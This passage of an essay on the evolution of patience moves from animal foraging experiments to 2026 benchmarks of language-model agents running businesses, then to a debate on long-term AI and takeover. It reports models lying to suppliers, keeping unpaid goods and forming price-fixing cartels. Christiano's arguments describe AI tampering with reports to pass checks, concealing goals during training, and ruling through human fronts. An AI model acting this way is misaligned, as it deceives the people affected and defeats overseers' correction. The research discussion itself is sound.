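Robson and Szentes (2008) found serious errors in this argument. If a 20-year-old mother saves for her newborn daughter, the daughter will take 20 years to reach her mother's current age, which implies an interest rate of about 3.5% a year. The same reasoning implies 2.3% for a 30-year-old mother, so no single rate can match both. Rogers also treated all offspring as equally valuable, although those who receive more from their mothers are more likely to survive. He also ignored the chance that a daughter would die before she received anything.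 In the later model by Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, sexual reproduction may even make people more patient, because it favours adults who put more into their own survival and less into their offspring's. Kinship is therefore a doubtful explanation for human impatience.

### The blue jay experiments

These models cover years and generations, but laboratory animals are impatient over delays of seconds. In 2001 the biologists David Stephens and D. Anderson suggested that these animals follow a short-sighted rule that works well in the wild. They tested this idea by giving captive blue jays two versions of the same problem.

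In the two-option version, a jay waited 30, 60 or 90 seconds and then chose either two food pellets after a short delay (5 or 50 seconds) or four pellets after a long one (60 or 90 seconds). Then the cycle began again. The other version imitated a patch of food. After the same wait, the jay hopped to a perch and received two pellets after the short delay. It could then leave, which started a new cycle, or stay for two more pellets. A jay that stayed got four pellets in the same total time as one that chose four in the two-option version.

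With delays of 5 and 60 seconds, the choices work out like this:

| Wait before each cycle | Pellets per minute from always taking two | Pellets per minute from always taking four | Time to the next two pellets after leaving | Time to the next two pellets after staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3.4 | 2.7 | 35 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 | 2.0 | 65 seconds | 55 seconds |
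| 90 seconds | 1.3 | 1.6 | 95 seconds | 55 seconds |

A jay that follows the short-sighted rule takes whichever option gives more food per second between the choice and the next delivery. In the two-option version, it always takes two pellets in 5 seconds over four in 60. The wait comes before the choice, so it doesn't affect the decision. In the patch version, the wait is part of the time between leaving and the next food, so it does count. The jay leaves when the wait is 30 seconds and stays when it is 60 or 90, which is the best long-run choice in each case.

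Stevens and Stephens show that this is no accident of the numbers. Let τ be the wait, t₁ the time to the first food, B₁, and t₂ the extra time to the second, B₂. Staying gives more food in the long run if

(B₁ + B₂) / (τ + t₁ + t₂) > B₁ / (τ + t₁)

This is true exactly when B₂/t₂ > B₁/(τ + t₁), because adding an activity raises an average rate only if the activity's rate is above that average. The second comparison is the short-sighted rule, so the jay needs to consider only the next delivery of food, much as an investor following the Kelly rule needs to consider only the next period.

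In the patch version, the jays roughly followed long-run intake in their choices and strongly preferred the better option when the difference was large. In the two-option version, they responded only weakly to long-run intake and took the smaller reward more often under almost all conditions. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* (Bourgeois-Gironde, 2012) describes a result that fits the rule less well, in which longer waits made the jays choose four pellets less often in the two-option version when the short delay was 5 seconds, although the rule predicts no change.

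In a two-option test, an animal might even gather more food with a short-sighted rule than with a far-sighted one. Animals judge short times more accurately than long ones, so they can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 from 13. An animal that adds the same eight-second wait to both options has to make the harder comparison, and its mistakes could lose it more food than ignoring the wait would.

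### Monkeys, rats and pigeons

Later experiments only partly support the short-sighted rule. Stephens and McLinn (2003), in *Choice and context*, found that jays treat travel time and search time as a single delay, as the rule requires. But their results did not support the idea that one simple rule explains both the patch and two-option versions of the problem. According to Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, those jays were about as impatient in the original patch version as in the two-option one, but much more patient in a new version where leaving led to the larger reward.

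Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested six pigeons with all three versions. In the two-option test, the pigeons tended to choose two helpings of grain after 55 seconds over four after 60. In the patch versions, they mostly stayed whether staying led to the larger reward or the smaller one, even when both rewards took 60 seconds. Their apparent patience when staying led to the larger reward was therefore probably just a preference for staying. Jays, which hide food in many places, may instead prefer to move on.

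The best evidence that two-option tests exaggerate impatience comes from monkeys. Blanchard and Hayden gave four rhesus monkeys both kinds of task in the same sessions. In the two-option task, their choices implied that a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. In the patch task, the first drink was 333 microlitres, and each later one was about 22 microlitres smaller. After leaving, a monkey waited 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds before the full amount was available again. A very impatient monkey would put off that wait by taking smaller and smaller drinks. All four monkeys left much earlier than their two-option choices predicted, and close to the time that would maximise their long-run intake. A monkey's impatience in one task on a given day also didn't predict its behaviour in the other.

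*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) found that rats, by contrast, tended to stay too long in patches. In one experiment, eight rats collected an average of 3.4 more rewards per patch than they should have. In another, the researchers moved three seconds of waiting from after each reward to before it. The total time stayed the same, so a rat that maximised long-run intake would not have changed its behaviour, but the rats left 2.3 rewards earlier. A formula that gives extra weight to immediate rewards explained their choices in both the foraging and the intertemporal choice tasks.

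Results for people are mixed too. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* found that people chose better in a foraging task than in a two-option task, but Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite a later study that found no difference. The jay experiments show that a short-sighted rule can work well in the long run, but they probably don't show that one such rule explains impatience across species.

### Storing food and waiting for it

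Some animals do provide for the distant future. Gray jays in the northern forests of North America store hundreds of food items a day in summer and seem to rely heavily on them in winter. But a bird could do this by instinct, with no idea that winter is coming.

Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* describes an experiment designed to test for planning. Scrub-jays spent some mornings in a room without breakfast and others in a room with ground-up food. They couldn't store the ground-up food, so they couldn't learn that storing food in the first room would help them. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave eight of the birds whole pine nuts, and they put most of their nuts in the room without breakfast. This looks like planning for the next morning, though a bird that just stored food where it had been hungry would do the same.

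Storing food doesn't require much patience. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* tested whether the birds preferred some delays to others when choosing where to store food, but the results were inconclusive. It argues that a bird deciding where to store food needs little impulse control because it isn't choosing whether to eat immediately.

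Some birds can also wait for better food. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Eurasian jays waited between 20 and 320 seconds for their favourite food when they could have had their second favourite at once. Jays that waited longer tended to do better on tests of intelligence. In *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays*, six crows chose the better, delayed food in 286 of 288 trials. The five Eurasian jays reliably did so when alone, but not with another bird nearby. They became less patient even when the other bird wasn't a competitor, so the risk of theft alone may not explain the change.

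### Where patience pays

The formula from Fawcett and colleagues suggests that patience should evolve where delayed food is secure and animals have little else to gain in the meantime. A spider loses almost nothing by waiting, since its web can catch a second insect while it eats the first. Stevens and Stephens use the same reasoning to explain why captive chimpanzees were more patient than bonobos. Wild bonobos have plenty of leafy plants to eat, while chimpanzees depend more on fruit, which is scarcer. But the two species differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *Caching economics*, Wein and Stephens varied the conditions directly and found that blue jays stored more food when their habitat was poor and the food was quick to handle.

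Impatience also appears outside artificial tests. In *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task*, some wild toutouwai, a New Zealand songbird, travelled further for better food, but others kept taking the nearest food. Toutouwai burn energy quickly and hunt prey that can move away, so taking the nearest food may suit them well.

Hanson concedes that competition has produced so little long-range planning, and these conditions help explain why. Most wild food spoils, moves or attracts thieves, and an animal that follows a rule about its next meal can gather nearly as much as one that plans carefully. But such a rule works only for the kinds of choice it evolved to handle. A pigeon that gives up half its food to save five seconds might do better if it could work out the consequences. Foresight should therefore help most when animals face choices unlike those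 their ancestors faced, which is also when sophisticated players did best in Robalino and Robson's model.

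## Language-model agents that run businesses in competition

Simulated businesses are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether AI systems gain from looking further ahead, and to the thought experiment of an AI chief executive. In several benchmarks from 2026, language models ran companies or football clubs for months or years of simulated time, sometimes competing with each other. The most successful models tended to forecast and plan better than the rest, but they were also better at other things, so a longer horizon may not explain their success.

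### Waiting for revenue

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash it holds at the end. Each week the model can set prices, buy advertising, fund research and search the company's records. Spending often comes weeks before the revenue it produces, and the simulation stops if the company runs out of money. The model's only memory between weeks is a file it writes for itself.

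Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked the models by their best runs:

| Manager | Cash after the best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
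| The other 12 models | Less than $0.1 million | 21 of 36 |

The fixed rules keep prices constant, concentrate on a few groups of customers and adjust capacity to recent use. They involve no forecasting, but the researchers chose them by trying many versions in the simulator. The rules therefore suit this particular market, while the models had to learn about it as they went. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which might do better.

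Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three of the weakest models. The two stronger models made much smaller errors when forecasting their cash four weeks ahead, and their notes contained more contingency plans, measured crudely by how often they used the word "if". They were also better at working out which advertising channel suited which customers, a skill that has little to do with foresight.

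The researchers also ran a version lasting only 50 days and told the models to maximise their cash. Every model finished below its starting balance. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are weak even at pursuing a short-term goal, which suggests that the full simulation is hard for reasons besides its length. Another possible explanation for the losses is that a company with no customers needs more than 50 days to recover what it spends on finding them. In that case, the best plan would be to spend very little, and the models failed to find it.

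CEO-Bench has only a simulated competitor, which raises customers' expectations over time, partly in response to the company's own improvements. When the researchers removed this competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Long-term investments lose some of their value when rivals respond to them, so a test with real rivals could give quite different results.

### Rivals that bid for the same players

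In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each model manages a football club for 20 simulated years. All 16 clubs in the league start with the same budget. Managers trade players, negotiate contracts, build facilities and train young players, and the club's board can fire them. The final score combines the club's sporting honours, the growth in its value and the value of its squad.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in two ways. Each model played three games alone against 15 scripted managers. Then all 15 models and one scripted manager played a single game in the same league. These are some of the scores, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets:

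| Model | Against scripted managers | Against the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 (1st) | 76.3 (1st) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 (2nd) | 39.7 (9th) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 (3rd) | 38.4 (10th) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 (5th) | 62.5 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 (9th) | 52.1 (3rd) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.6 (13th) | 0.2 (15th) |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the changes in rank could be due to luck, because the models played each other only once.

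Leads lasted much longer against scripted managers than against other models. In each of the four highest-scoring solo games, the model kept winning the league every year until the end. When the models played each other, ten of them won the title at least once, and the champion kept the title in only 2 of 19 seasons. Wang and colleagues explain that adaptive rivals bid talented players away from the leader. An early advantage may therefore compound much less than it does for the patient savers in Ramsey's and Becker's models, whose rivals don't try to take their capital.

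Early results were a poor guide to the final order, so a five-year benchmark would have favoured different models. In one set of solo games, the rank correlation between scores after five years and final scores was only 0.19. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. In the shared league, Gemini 3 Flash led after five years but finished 13th. Fable 5 spent the middle of that game in mid-table while it built up assets.

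Cutting investments that pay off slowly near the end was the behaviour most closely associated with a high score. Fable 5 reduced its spending decisions on facilities and youth training from 2.4 a season to 0.8 in the last four years. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building facilities in year 19, with almost no time left to benefit. An agent can therefore do badly by planning beyond the period its goal covers.

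Higher-scoring models also renewed contracts earlier and kept less idle cash. Fable 5 typically began negotiating 18 months before a contract expired, compared with 10 months for Claude Opus 4.8. These associations are only moderately strong. The one with idle cash arises partly because the scoring formula discounts large reserves. Models that used more computation didn't score higher.

Knowing the right long-term plan wasn't enough either. Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and again in year 19 that it should turn its reserves into young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent, 21 times its original budget for players.

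### Gains at the market's expense

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight identical firms in one market for 500 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash and sets its prices, stock levels, marketing and research once a week. Its score is roughly its profit, with unsold stock valued at what it would fetch in a quick sale.

The researchers wanted to know how each model affected its rivals as well as how much it earned. They ran the same market with the model in charge of a firm and again with a fixed set of rules in charge of that firm. The other seven models kept their places and could adapt. The main experiment had 27 runs, covering nine line-ups under three sets of random conditions, and the researchers added 26 runs to check the results. These are average results in thousands of dollars:

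| Manager | Score | Own gain over the fixed rules | Effect on each rival | Effect on all eight firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | +116 | +50 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | +132 | −32 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | +23 | +19 | +157 |
| Fixed rules | −47 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −14 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | +16 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −74 | −573 |
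| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −19 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −26 | −640 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the fixed rules at one firm, that firm earned $132,000 more, but its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less, so the eight firms' combined profit fell by $90,000. GPT-6 Astra increased its own profit and, on average, its rivals' too, although the eight firms together still lost money.

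Whether Astra or Sol had the greater competitive advantage depends on the measure. Astra had the higher average score, but replacing the fixed rules with Sol widened the firm's lead over its average rival by about $163,000, compared with $66,000 for Astra. If survival depended on relative position, as in Schaffer's example of the spiteful firm, Sol's approach might be better.

Astra repeatedly cut surplus stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, won more orders and then shrank the firm as demand weakened. Astra's rivals tended to save more by cutting their spending than they lost in revenue, while Sol's rivals tended to lose more revenue than they saved. Yan and colleagues offer these patterns as possible explanations but haven't tested them. The effects on rivals varied considerably between runs. Sol reduced the market's total profit under two of the three sets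 of conditions.

The fixed rules, which the researchers had again chosen through a search in the simulator, outperformed five of the eight models. Results from both benchmarks suggest that a simple policy suited to its market can beat an agent that plans more elaborately but understands the market less well.

### Vending machines in the same location

The safety-testing company Andon Labs runs a smaller competition. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model's score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

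*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published in September 2026, reports four Arena games between three models. GPT-6 Sol won three of them:

| Model | Average balance alone (6 runs) | Average balance in competition (4 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, understated its previous supplier's prices by about 20% when dealing with a new one. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that it hadn't paid for. Misconduct may have milder consequences in this simulation than in a real business. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because another language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that a real supplier wouldn't believe. The business also ends after a year, so a model has little reason to protect its reputation beyond that.

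Models in earlier games tried to fix prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Andon Labs has also started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest with real customers in which AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses listed had lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they had made 12 sales in total. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to judge the agents' plans.

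### Changing only the instructions

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, came closest to varying the horizon alone. They used the same model, Gemini Pro, for every player and changed the instructions. In one of their games, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. With two firms producing x and y, the first firm's profit in a round is

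x(15 − x − y)

If both firms maximise their profit for the current round, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both cut output to 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could then gain in the short run by producing more.

A longer planning horizon had a limited effect on its own. Agents told to maximise their profit for the current round and ignore later ones settled at the selfish outcome. Agents told to maximise their total profit over many rounds recognised that the game would continue, but they changed their choices very slowly, and the result depended on where they started. They tended to reach the cooperative outcome when they were also told that everyone could gain by holding back.

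Cooperation also faded near the end. In one game, an agent that had been producing 3.75 raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in the final round. Students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment similarly defected in the last few rounds.

Yao and colleagues never matched a myopic agent against a far-sighted one, so the experiment can't show which would earn more. But the profit formula shows what could happen if the myopic agent always made its best reply to the other's last choice:

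| Far-sighted agent's approach | Its output | Myopic agent's output | Its profit per round | Myopic agent's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to cooperate | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Commit to high output | 7.5 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 14.1 |

The far-sighted agent loses by a wide margin if it keeps waiting for cooperation that never comes. If it commits to high output, it earns twice as much as its rival, much like the planner that exploits a learner in Deng and colleagues' work. It earns only 18.75 in the first round, before the myopic agent reacts, so the commitment beats earning 25 every round only over four or more rounds. A longer horizon makes this strategy worth considering, but the agent still has to recognise what kind of opponent it faces.

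### Separating horizon from ability

The main weakness of the business benchmarks is that their models differ in general ability as well as planning horizon, so the rankings can't show how much foresight contributed. The software around the model also affects the results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in CEO-Bench when Chen and colleagues ran them in their makers' own coding tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day.

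Researchers can't easily correct for this by using a general measure of ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index of general capabilities from the research group Epoch AI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Yet Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, 2026). It suspected throughout that it was taking a test, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

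A better experiment would put copies of one model in charge of all eight firms in CEO Arena, with the same tools, information and computing budget. Each week, the researchers would tell some copies to maximise their firm's value 30 days later and others to maximise it 300 days later. Because these dates would keep moving forward, no agent would have a reason to stop investing as the simulation ended. The researchers could check whether the instructions worked by counting the research projects each agent starts. These projects typically take 45 to 150 days, so agents with a 30-day horizon should start very few.

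Changing the instructions for one firm at a time would show how much its horizon affects its own profit and its rivals'. The researchers should measure this at several dates, since far-sighted firms might fall behind before they pull ahead. They could also vary the number of far-sighted firms from one to seven, to see whether foresight becomes less valuable as it spreads, as accurate forecasts do in Brock and Hommes's market. In some runs, they could tell rivals each firm's horizon, to test whether being visibly short-sighted protects an agent, as it does in Heller's model.

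This experiment would vary how far ahead the agents' goals lie. Testing lookahead depth would require a different change, such as giving every agent the 300-day goal but having some of them forecast the results of their choices four weeks ahead and others forty.

### Long tasks without long-term goals

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that task horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks. In March 2025, the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, that task length had reached 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

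The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if METR has misjudged how long the tasks take people. In that case, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

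Progress on checkable tasks may also overstate what models can do in a business. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests of judgement in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

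Even a very long task horizon wouldn't show that a system has long-term goals. Translating a long novel might take a person several months. An AI system could do it in a few hours, and its goal could end when it delivers the text, with no concern for whether anyone reads it.

Instructions can also change a system's goal horizon without changing its abilities. Chen and colleagues gave models a 500-day goal in one experiment and a 50-day goal in another. A company could likewise tell a highly capable model to maximise this quarter's profit, and the model might use all its skill to do so, even if that harmed the company over the next decade.

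## The dispute over long-term AI against humans with short-term AI

If a company can give a highly capable AI a goal that ends this quarter, people may get most of the benefit of AI without building systems that have distant goals. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that people with short-term AI would not be easy for a long-term AI to beat. In the comments, researchers who worry about AI risk disputed nearly every premise, and both authors replied.

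### The two firms

Barak and Edelman assess the fear that AI systems with long-term goals will take control from humanity. They assume for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform present-day humans in many fields, and that an AI could carry out strategies over years. They distinguish short-term from long-term AI by the time horizon of its goals. Choosing stocks to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, and so is designing a bridge, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal.

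Barak and Edelman point out that humans facing a hostile AI will have AI too, whereas stories about AI taking over usually set a superior AI against unaided humans. They imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. To take control of the world, a long-term AI would have to beat opponents like the first firm. They conclude that the danger depends on the strong hypothesis that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If so, any company or country that limited itself to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

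One commenter suggested that almost everyone might adopt long-term systems even if long-term goals improved a system only as much as 50% more computing power would. The saving models support this worry, because small differences in growth compound in them until one side owns nearly everything. But the commenter also noted that short-term systems could become the norm if enough governments, companies and researchers agreed that long-term ones were more dangerous.

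### How far ahead skill pays

The central premise is that intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with other work. Barak and Edelman illustrate it with a sketch of how well anyone could predict events at different distances into the future, and how much ability that would take. More distant events are less certain, and forecasting them well takes more skill and data. Beyond some point, the world is too chaotic for even the best forecaster to improve on a simple rule of thumb, so extra ability no longer helps. Skill therefore matters most at intermediate distances, just as heavy computation is most useful for weather forecasts of days to weeks.

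Improvements in forecasting ability have diminishing returns. If forecast errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once its error reaches 100%, a forecaster who starts with a 1% error has about 13 useful days. Halving that starting error adds only two days, and making it a hundred times smaller adds only about 13.

Those extra days could still be decisive. Another commenter said that an army that could predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might win a war, and that a slightly better forecast of asset prices can make an investor rich. Some things can also be predicted very far ahead, such as how long the sun will last.

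Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Chaos makes forecasts lose all their value when a system stays within fixed bounds, as the weather does, because the effects of the starting conditions eventually fade, leaving only long-run averages. Wealth and technology also have physical limits, but humanity is far from them, and both have kept growing instead of settling into a stable pattern. Kosoy concluded that an AI would have plenty of room to plan better than people.

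Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. Simple methods predict the first about as well as complicated ones do, while the second is noise over the long run. Complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so simple rules should win in the end. Kosoy found this suspect without a more rigorous argument. Kosoy added that processes run at many speeds, and a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do next.

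Barak's reply is a stronger argument about predicting growth than about causing it. Even if everyone knows that an economy will grow by about 2% a year, a firm that finds a way to grow by 4% will still pull ahead. The patient household in the saving example pulled ahead by saving more each year, without forecasting anything.

The premise about chaos is therefore mainly a reason to doubt the value of large lookahead depth, while the conclusion concerns AIs with distant goals. One of Barak's own examples shows that an AI can pursue a distant goal without looking far ahead. Asked about AI that works autonomously for long periods, Barak predicted that a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by splitting the trip into many short drives. Such a car reaches a distant destination without needing to predict the traffic in Nevada while it is still in Ohio.

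### The intelligence of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about people. If long-term strategy rewarded the ability to process information, they argue, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above average. They cite figures for Swedish men from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the army's entrance tests. These are some of them:

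| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
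| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Because firms pay their leaders so much, Barak and Edelman doubt that the firms are overlooking cleverer candidates who would do better.

Several commenters answered that firms select chief executives for many traits at once. The cleverest people are rare, and few of them also have the charisma, experience and luck the job requires. The average intelligence of chief executives could therefore be modest even if more intelligence always helped.

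A rough calculation supports this objection, but only up to a point. Suppose large firms hire leaders from the top 0.1% in overall suitability, who average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and that suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with intelligence. These leaders would then average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. Intelligence would help at every level but account for only about 6% of the differences in suitability. An AI that was average in everything else would need to be more than 13 standard deviations above the human mean in intelligence to be as suitable as a typical chief executive. Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold that far outside the human range, and an AI might also be above average in other traits.

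Scores in the table also rise with the size of the firm, which is evidence against the interpretation in the essay. A commenter cited another study of Swedish data, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which found that cognitive ability rose steadily with both company assets and executive pay, although the effect was not very large. Edelman, who posted as benedelman, conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, but added that if a cleverer leader would do better, a human leader might get the whole benefit from short-term AI. Barak allowed that something might change at an IQ of 1,000, but saw no evidence for it.

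### Work that people can check

In the human-led firm, an AI adviser might propose selling a product at a loss and explain that this would raise market share, which managers can measure. In the other firm, an AI chief executive might choose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be fully justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to trust it blindly and follow the strategy for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman think boards would refuse. They also expect people to understand most good ideas once an AI has found them, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, for example, though humanity took thousands of years to discover it.

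One commenter argued that this arrangement could not last. Jeff Bezos could read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, while an AI running Amazon could take in tens of millions of times as much information, including records of individual customers' behavior. If absorbing far more information would lead to better decisions, the AI-run firm has an advantage. If instead the short-term systems do the analysis that determines the strategy, the human leader is unnecessary and the firm has in effect built a long-term AI out of short-term ones.

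This seems to be the best objection to the thought experiment, because it applies even if nobody can see far ahead. Barak answered that an AI chief executive might well match a human one or do somewhat better, but would not dominate as chess programs do. Barak also expected people to trust human leaders more, and people often choose leaders for compatible interests rather than brilliance. Kosoy replied that an AI could rule through a human front, a role plenty of people would volunteer for to gain money and status.

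Barak also disagreed with Christiano, the alignment researcher who had argued that natural selection favours patience, about how well people could check AI's work. Barak described a company in which one AI writes software, another tests it, and managers judge each new feature by a simple measure such as how fast the website loads. Christiano compared the managers to people without software expertise overseeing senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. The engineers could argue about each other's code and propose tests, but their overseers would struggle to tell who was right. Christiano thought that companies would divide work as Barak described, and he was fairly optimistic that such checks could keep working even when AI surpassed people, but he thought it was unclear how far.

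Some of Barak's own evidence also suggests caution. OpenAI researchers had trained one model to predict how people would score a language model's answers, then trained the language model to raise the predicted scores. The scores people actually gave rose at first, but fell with enough training. Barak took this as a reason to give AI systems concrete, measurable goals. It also shows that optimizing a measure too far can make results worse when the measure only approximates what people want, as most measures of a company's success do.

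### Where long-term goals might come from

Barak and Edelman expect companies to train powerful AI on short-term objectives, because long-term ones provide too little feedback to learn from. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward 60% of the time in a 10-step task, but only 0.6% of the time in a 100-step task. A company also can't rerun last year to test a different decision, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

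They also argue that a short-term objective won't reliably produce a long-term goal unless the two are connected. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of human writing. Suppose an ordinary word adds 3 points to its prediction error, while repeating "blah" adds 12 points for each of the first ten repetitions and almost nothing after that. Over 1,000 words, repeating "blah" would add about 120 points instead of 3,000. GPT-3 doesn't accept more error on the first ten words to reduce its error on the rest, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

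Christiano accepted that short training objectives make it harder for AI to learn complex long-term skills, but thought they did much less to prevent it from developing long-term goals. A model trained to predict words already learns much about how events unfold over years, so a little extra training might be enough to get it to use that knowledge to pursue distant outcomes. Barak, posting as boazbarak, replied to another commenter that learning from whole tasks takes more "tricks" as the horizon grows. If costs rise and returns shrink, companies may for a long time find it economical to stop well short of the horizons needed to take over the world.

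Christiano also described two ways in which companies might end up with long-term AI when they wanted only short-term work. In the first, a company wants good software. Its staff could judge the code by reading it, but they usually learn more by running it and watching the results. Judging by results rewards an AI for writing good code, but also for faking user reports or deleting records of faults. Weeks later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will catch later, which would give it a longer goal horizon than anyone intended.

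Christiano pictured a population in which 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and the rest have short-term ones. Suppose all the short-term systems tamper when they can, each round of later checks removes 90% of them, and the long-term systems behave well enough to pass every time. Long-term systems would make up 34% of the remaining population after one round and 84% after two. In this example, selection favours a long goal horizon even though no system plans better than the others.

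Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore a problem that hurt them. A deceptive AI would be like a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which firms spend money to prevent, and at least some of the damage would come to light. Another commenter expected society to bear most of the harm, as it does when doctors overuse antibiotics. Each company would have an easy way to make the visible failures disappear and little reason to check whether it had fixed the cause. Christiano guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if companies kept using roughly the same training methods.

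In the second route, an AI happens to acquire some long-term goal during training. If it understands its situation, it will perform well so that further training does not change the goal. Many different long-term goals would lead to the same good performance, so the trainers could not tell from its behaviour which one it had. Christiano estimated a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem that arises soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

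Edelman called this speculative but plausible, yet argued that an AI that simply wants to do the task should usually outperform one with an ulterior goal. The first can improve through training on many examples, while the second has to work out afresh each time that doing the task well serves its goal. Edelman also argued that such deception would have to happen almost every time for the hypothesis about long-term AI to hold, since otherwise people could use the systems that were not deceptive. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but said people might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

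### Winning without a long plan

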